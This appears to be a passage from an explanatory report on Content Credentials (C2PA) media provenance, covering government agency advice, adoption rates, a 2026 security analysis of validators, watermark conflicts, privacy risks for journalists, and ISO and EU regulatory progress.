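At the launch in January 2025, the NSA's Candice Rockell Gerstner called secure, widespread adoption of provenance standards a "must" now that "seeing is no longer believing", Edwards reported.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, was upbeat about Content Credentials that spring when Muncaster (2025) interviewed him for *Could Content Credentials Be the Answer to the Deepfake Threat?* He said that all five big camera makers supported them. Ten weeks earlier, the agencies had found no working support from Canon, Fujifilm or Nikon, so he may have been counting companies that had only promised it. He also wanted people "to be sceptical of content without them", which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' warning not to distrust media just because it lacks provenance information.

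Muncaster's other interviewees disagreed about how to prevent payment fraud. Will Allen of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, thought Content Credentials could help against business email compromise. David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro preferred having finance staff double- or triple-check large transfers, so that a criminal would have to fool two or three people. Sancho's advice is more useful against a fake executive on a call.

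The coalition has grown since then. C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, and according to C2PA, TikTok joined its steering committee in July. But signed pictures are still rare online. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, scans online images for manifests and reports the results in *C2PA content credentials*. It found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in mid-2026, up from 0.09% in May. The scans don't measure how many pictures photographers signed, because websites may have stripped some credentials before publication.

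### What did the agencies say next?

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Britain's NCSC, which both helped write the sheet, were more reserved later in 2025. Their joint paper, *Public content provenance for organizations*, describes public provenance technologies such as signing cameras as "developing, but immature" and calls C2PA a major standard that is "still under development".

The two agencies warn that systems introduced now may quickly become obsolete, and they suggest partial or trial projects. They also say provenance may be less effective, or worse value, than other ways of earning public trust. They discuss C2PA alongside trusted time-stamps, public ledgers and web archives.

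The January sheet compared provenance to a nutrition label, which a food company writes about its own product. The Canadian and British agencies instead compare it to a notary, an independent witness whom both sides trust. They doubt that organisations which "self-sign" their records will gain much trust. This doesn't contradict the sheet, but it is a better guide to how much an organisation should spend.

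In October 2026 the British government's Government Communications, part of the Cabinet Office, said it would run its own trial of Content Credentials on some digital content over the following weeks, so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm where that content came from. This is a good use of the technology because the government can tell people to expect its signature.

The announcement, though, overstates what free tools can do when it says they can "instantly" show whether someone edited the content or used AI. The tools can only report what the signer recorded. The announcement also refers readers to Adobe's Inspect, a validator that security researchers had criticised six months earlier.

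### What did the 2026 security analysis find?

That criticism comes from *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which eleven researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), published in April 2026. One of them, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026). Another, Edward Zieglar, works for the NSA, but that doesn't make the findings the agency's position.

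The researchers studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of C2PA's conformance programme. They also used formal methods, which means describing a security protocol mathematically and searching for cases that violate its rules. They judged the system against five goals.

| Goal | Who set it | What a validator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Detect tampering with the credential |
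| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Detect changes to the protected parts of the file |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Detect changes anywhere in the file |
| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | Agree with the signing device about the time |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Reach the same verdict as other validators using the same rules |

The researchers concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 meet none of these goals, including the two that C2PA set for itself. C2PA never set the other three, so it would be harsh to fault it for missing them.

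The most serious weakness is that validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. If someone misuses a signing key, forged pictures can keep passing validation even after the key's owner has reported the misuse, which defeats all five goals.

In September 2025, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the Nikon camera's signing feature. He showed that the camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November. Months later, Adobe's Inspect still showed the signature on such an image as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

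C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what someone is viewing. But it allows only these live queries and forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which the researchers argue would protect privacy better. They seem right, because a validator that downloads the full list doesn't reveal to the issuer which certificate it is checking.

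C2PA's security guidance offers a partial defence, because it allows a manifest to remain valid even if the issuer later revokes the certificate. That makes sense for genuine photographs taken before a key leaked. But the rule would also protect the Nikon image, which is a known fake, and a viewer would at least want a warning.

The researchers found four other weaknesses:

- **Time-stamps.** Someone can replace the date on a signed file, and validators will display the new one without saying that it may not be the original. The date is often what people are arguing about, as in C2PA's own example of an old video of unrest presented as recent.
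- **Contradictory results.** Validators can disagree about whether the same file is valid, and even about whether AI made it.
- **Unprotected parts.** C2PA lets signers leave some data outside the signature's protection so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with location. The researchers changed the location in one of its pictures, and a conforming validator displayed the false one.
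- **Expiry.** An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was the same. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA's conformance programme is unlikely to catch such problems. According to the researchers, it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, sets no security requirements for validators and doesn't examine source code.

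Failing to meet any of the five goals is less serious for everyday use than it sounds. It means that an attacker can defeat each goal in some circumstances, and the revocation weakness matters only once someone has misused a key. The researchers object only to how C2PA has put the underlying cryptography together, not to the cryptography itself. An ordinary edit to a protected part of a picture should still break the signature.

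C2PA has fixed some of the problems. The researchers say version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. C2PA described the security changes in version 2.3 only briefly, as updates to how it validates data and detects tampering. It does not appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis.

C2PA's 2025 white paper distinguishes the specification from the products that implement it. That is a fair defence against criticism over the camera flaw, which was Nikon's to fix. It doesn't excuse the missing revocation check, because the specification makes that check optional.

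### Can police and archives rely on credentials?

The advice has not held up where it relies on Content Credentials alone. The 2025 sheet suggested signing crime scene photographs and archive scans, but the researchers advise against using C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures until it improves.

In court, lawyers may dispute when and where someone took a photograph. The researchers changed both of these details, among others, without a validator detecting it. A police force could still sign its photographs, but it would also need its usual custody records and a securely stored original. The sheet's advice to keep originals in read-only storage is therefore more important than it looked in January 2025.

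Arizona's image failed after a year, but archives need records to last for decades. The Canadian and British agencies had already warned that it could be difficult to prove recorded testimony genuine after more than 25 years, because the companies behind certificates and time-stamps may have closed. They expect long-term systems to depend on copies and ledgers spread across several organisations, an approach that is still at an early stage and can be expensive.

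The sheet's ransomware example is safer because a company can check whether a leaked file is its own by comparing it with the copy it kept, whatever has happened to the certificate.

### Which combinations does Microsoft trust?

Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, studied the limits of the technology before the April analysis appeared. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) looked for methods that give "high-confidence" results, meaning that under defined conditions someone can verify with certainty the claims about a file's origin and edits.

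| Evidence | Can it give high confidence? |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest, signed in a secure environment | Yes |
| An invisible watermark that leads to such a manifest | Yes |
| A manifest signed by a conventional offline camera | No, the camera needs secure hardware |
| A fingerprint match | No, but it can help a forensic investigator |

This supports the sheet's advice on using watermarks for durable credentials but weakens its advice on fingerprints, because only watermarks can recover a lost manifest reliably enough to show the public. The finding about cameras is a bigger problem for the agencies, because signing at capture gives the fullest history. Young and colleagues say that cameras need a secure enclave, an isolated area of hardware that protects the signing process. Since version 2.3, signing certificates can indicate how secure a device is, so a validator could treat a well-protected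 camera differently from a weak one.

The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, a real video of a crime could appear to carry proof that AI made it. To reduce confusion, Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. They also want tools to show where a picture was edited, which would help viewers distinguish a small retouch from an invented scene.

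Hiding weaker results would leave photographers with ordinary cameras little to show the public, and people might wrongly dismiss their pictures. The study acknowledges this risk and recommends more research on how to display provenance.

"Certainty" also seems too strong after the April analysis. Even a very secure camera doesn't protect a viewer whose validator ignores revoked certificates. Young and colleagues do recommend updating the lists of trusted signers after security incidents, which would deal with part of the problem.

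### What if the credential and the watermark disagree?

Watermarks and credentials can contradict each other, and common tools don't detect the conflict because they check the two separately. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They gave each image an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-made. They then signed copies with credentials that either disclosed the use of AI or presented the image as edited by a person, and both kinds passed validation.

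The team also built a check that uses both signals together. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including some that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The result is promising, but the test covered only one image generator and one watermark, which the researchers had added themselves. The check also depends on images having a watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

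The experiment used certificates the researchers had issued to themselves, so a validator using C2PA's trust list should not have marked the files as "trusted". Even with a listed certificate, the credential would still have been false. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the manifest for newly created content should state what kind of source it came from. But an editing program may receive an AI image with no such record, and then it has no source information to pass on.

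A contradiction between signals doesn't prove which one is wrong, since people can fake some watermarks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review from September, sensibly treats such a contradiction as a reason for a person to investigate.

### Do Content Credentials threaten privacy?

Content Credentials can create privacy risks, particularly for journalists and activists. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research that ended in June 2025, acknowledges that the standard has two protections. Creators are supposed to choose whether to use it, and they can redact some sensitive information, such as location. But they can't redact everything, and C2PA admits in its own study of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

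The human rights group WITNESS went further in July 2026 with *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which explores seven scenarios. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes one about a documentary filmmaker. Her editing software adds her name to every file by default, and the setting to turn this off is in a panel she has never opened. She believes she is anonymous when she sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

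The scenario is invented, but it shows a real weakness in the opt-in defence. C2PA can ask software makers to offer users a choice, but this won't protect users who don't know they have one.

WITNESS has other concerns that redacting a single file would not address. Someone could combine dates, places and device details from months of published pictures to work out who took them or where the photographer had been. Checking a credential can also create a record of who looked at it, the same problem that led C2PA to make revocation checks optional. And a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed work, without any change to the specification.

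The report does not argue for abandoning Content Credentials. Jacobo Castellanos, who wrote the report, co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*. When he presented the report in Geneva, he called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

These risks give newsrooms that handle anonymous footage more reason to adopt C2PA's compromise, which is to publish a trimmed manifest and keep the full one internally.

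### Were the agencies right about ISO and the EU?

The advice on Content Credentials was too optimistic that ISO, the international standards body, would approve the C2PA specification as ISO 22144. In January 2025 the project was on a fast track and had reached the Draft International Standard stage, according to *Authenticity of Information*, a project listing from DIN, Germany's standards institute. By July 2026 DIN listed it as a committee draft, which is an earlier stage.

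DIN doesn't explain the change, but the draft had met some opposition. ASIS&T, the information science association, voted "No", according to its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. It objected to outdated references to other standards, not to security issues.

The agencies were right that EU labelling duties would start in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but isn't since 2 August. The EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to mark their output, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible, according to COBALT, another law firm.

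The Commission also published a code of practice on how to mark and label such content. The code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

These rules help with only half of what the agencies wanted. They require AI companies to disclose synthetic media, but create no new duty for newspapers to sign the genuine photographs they publish.
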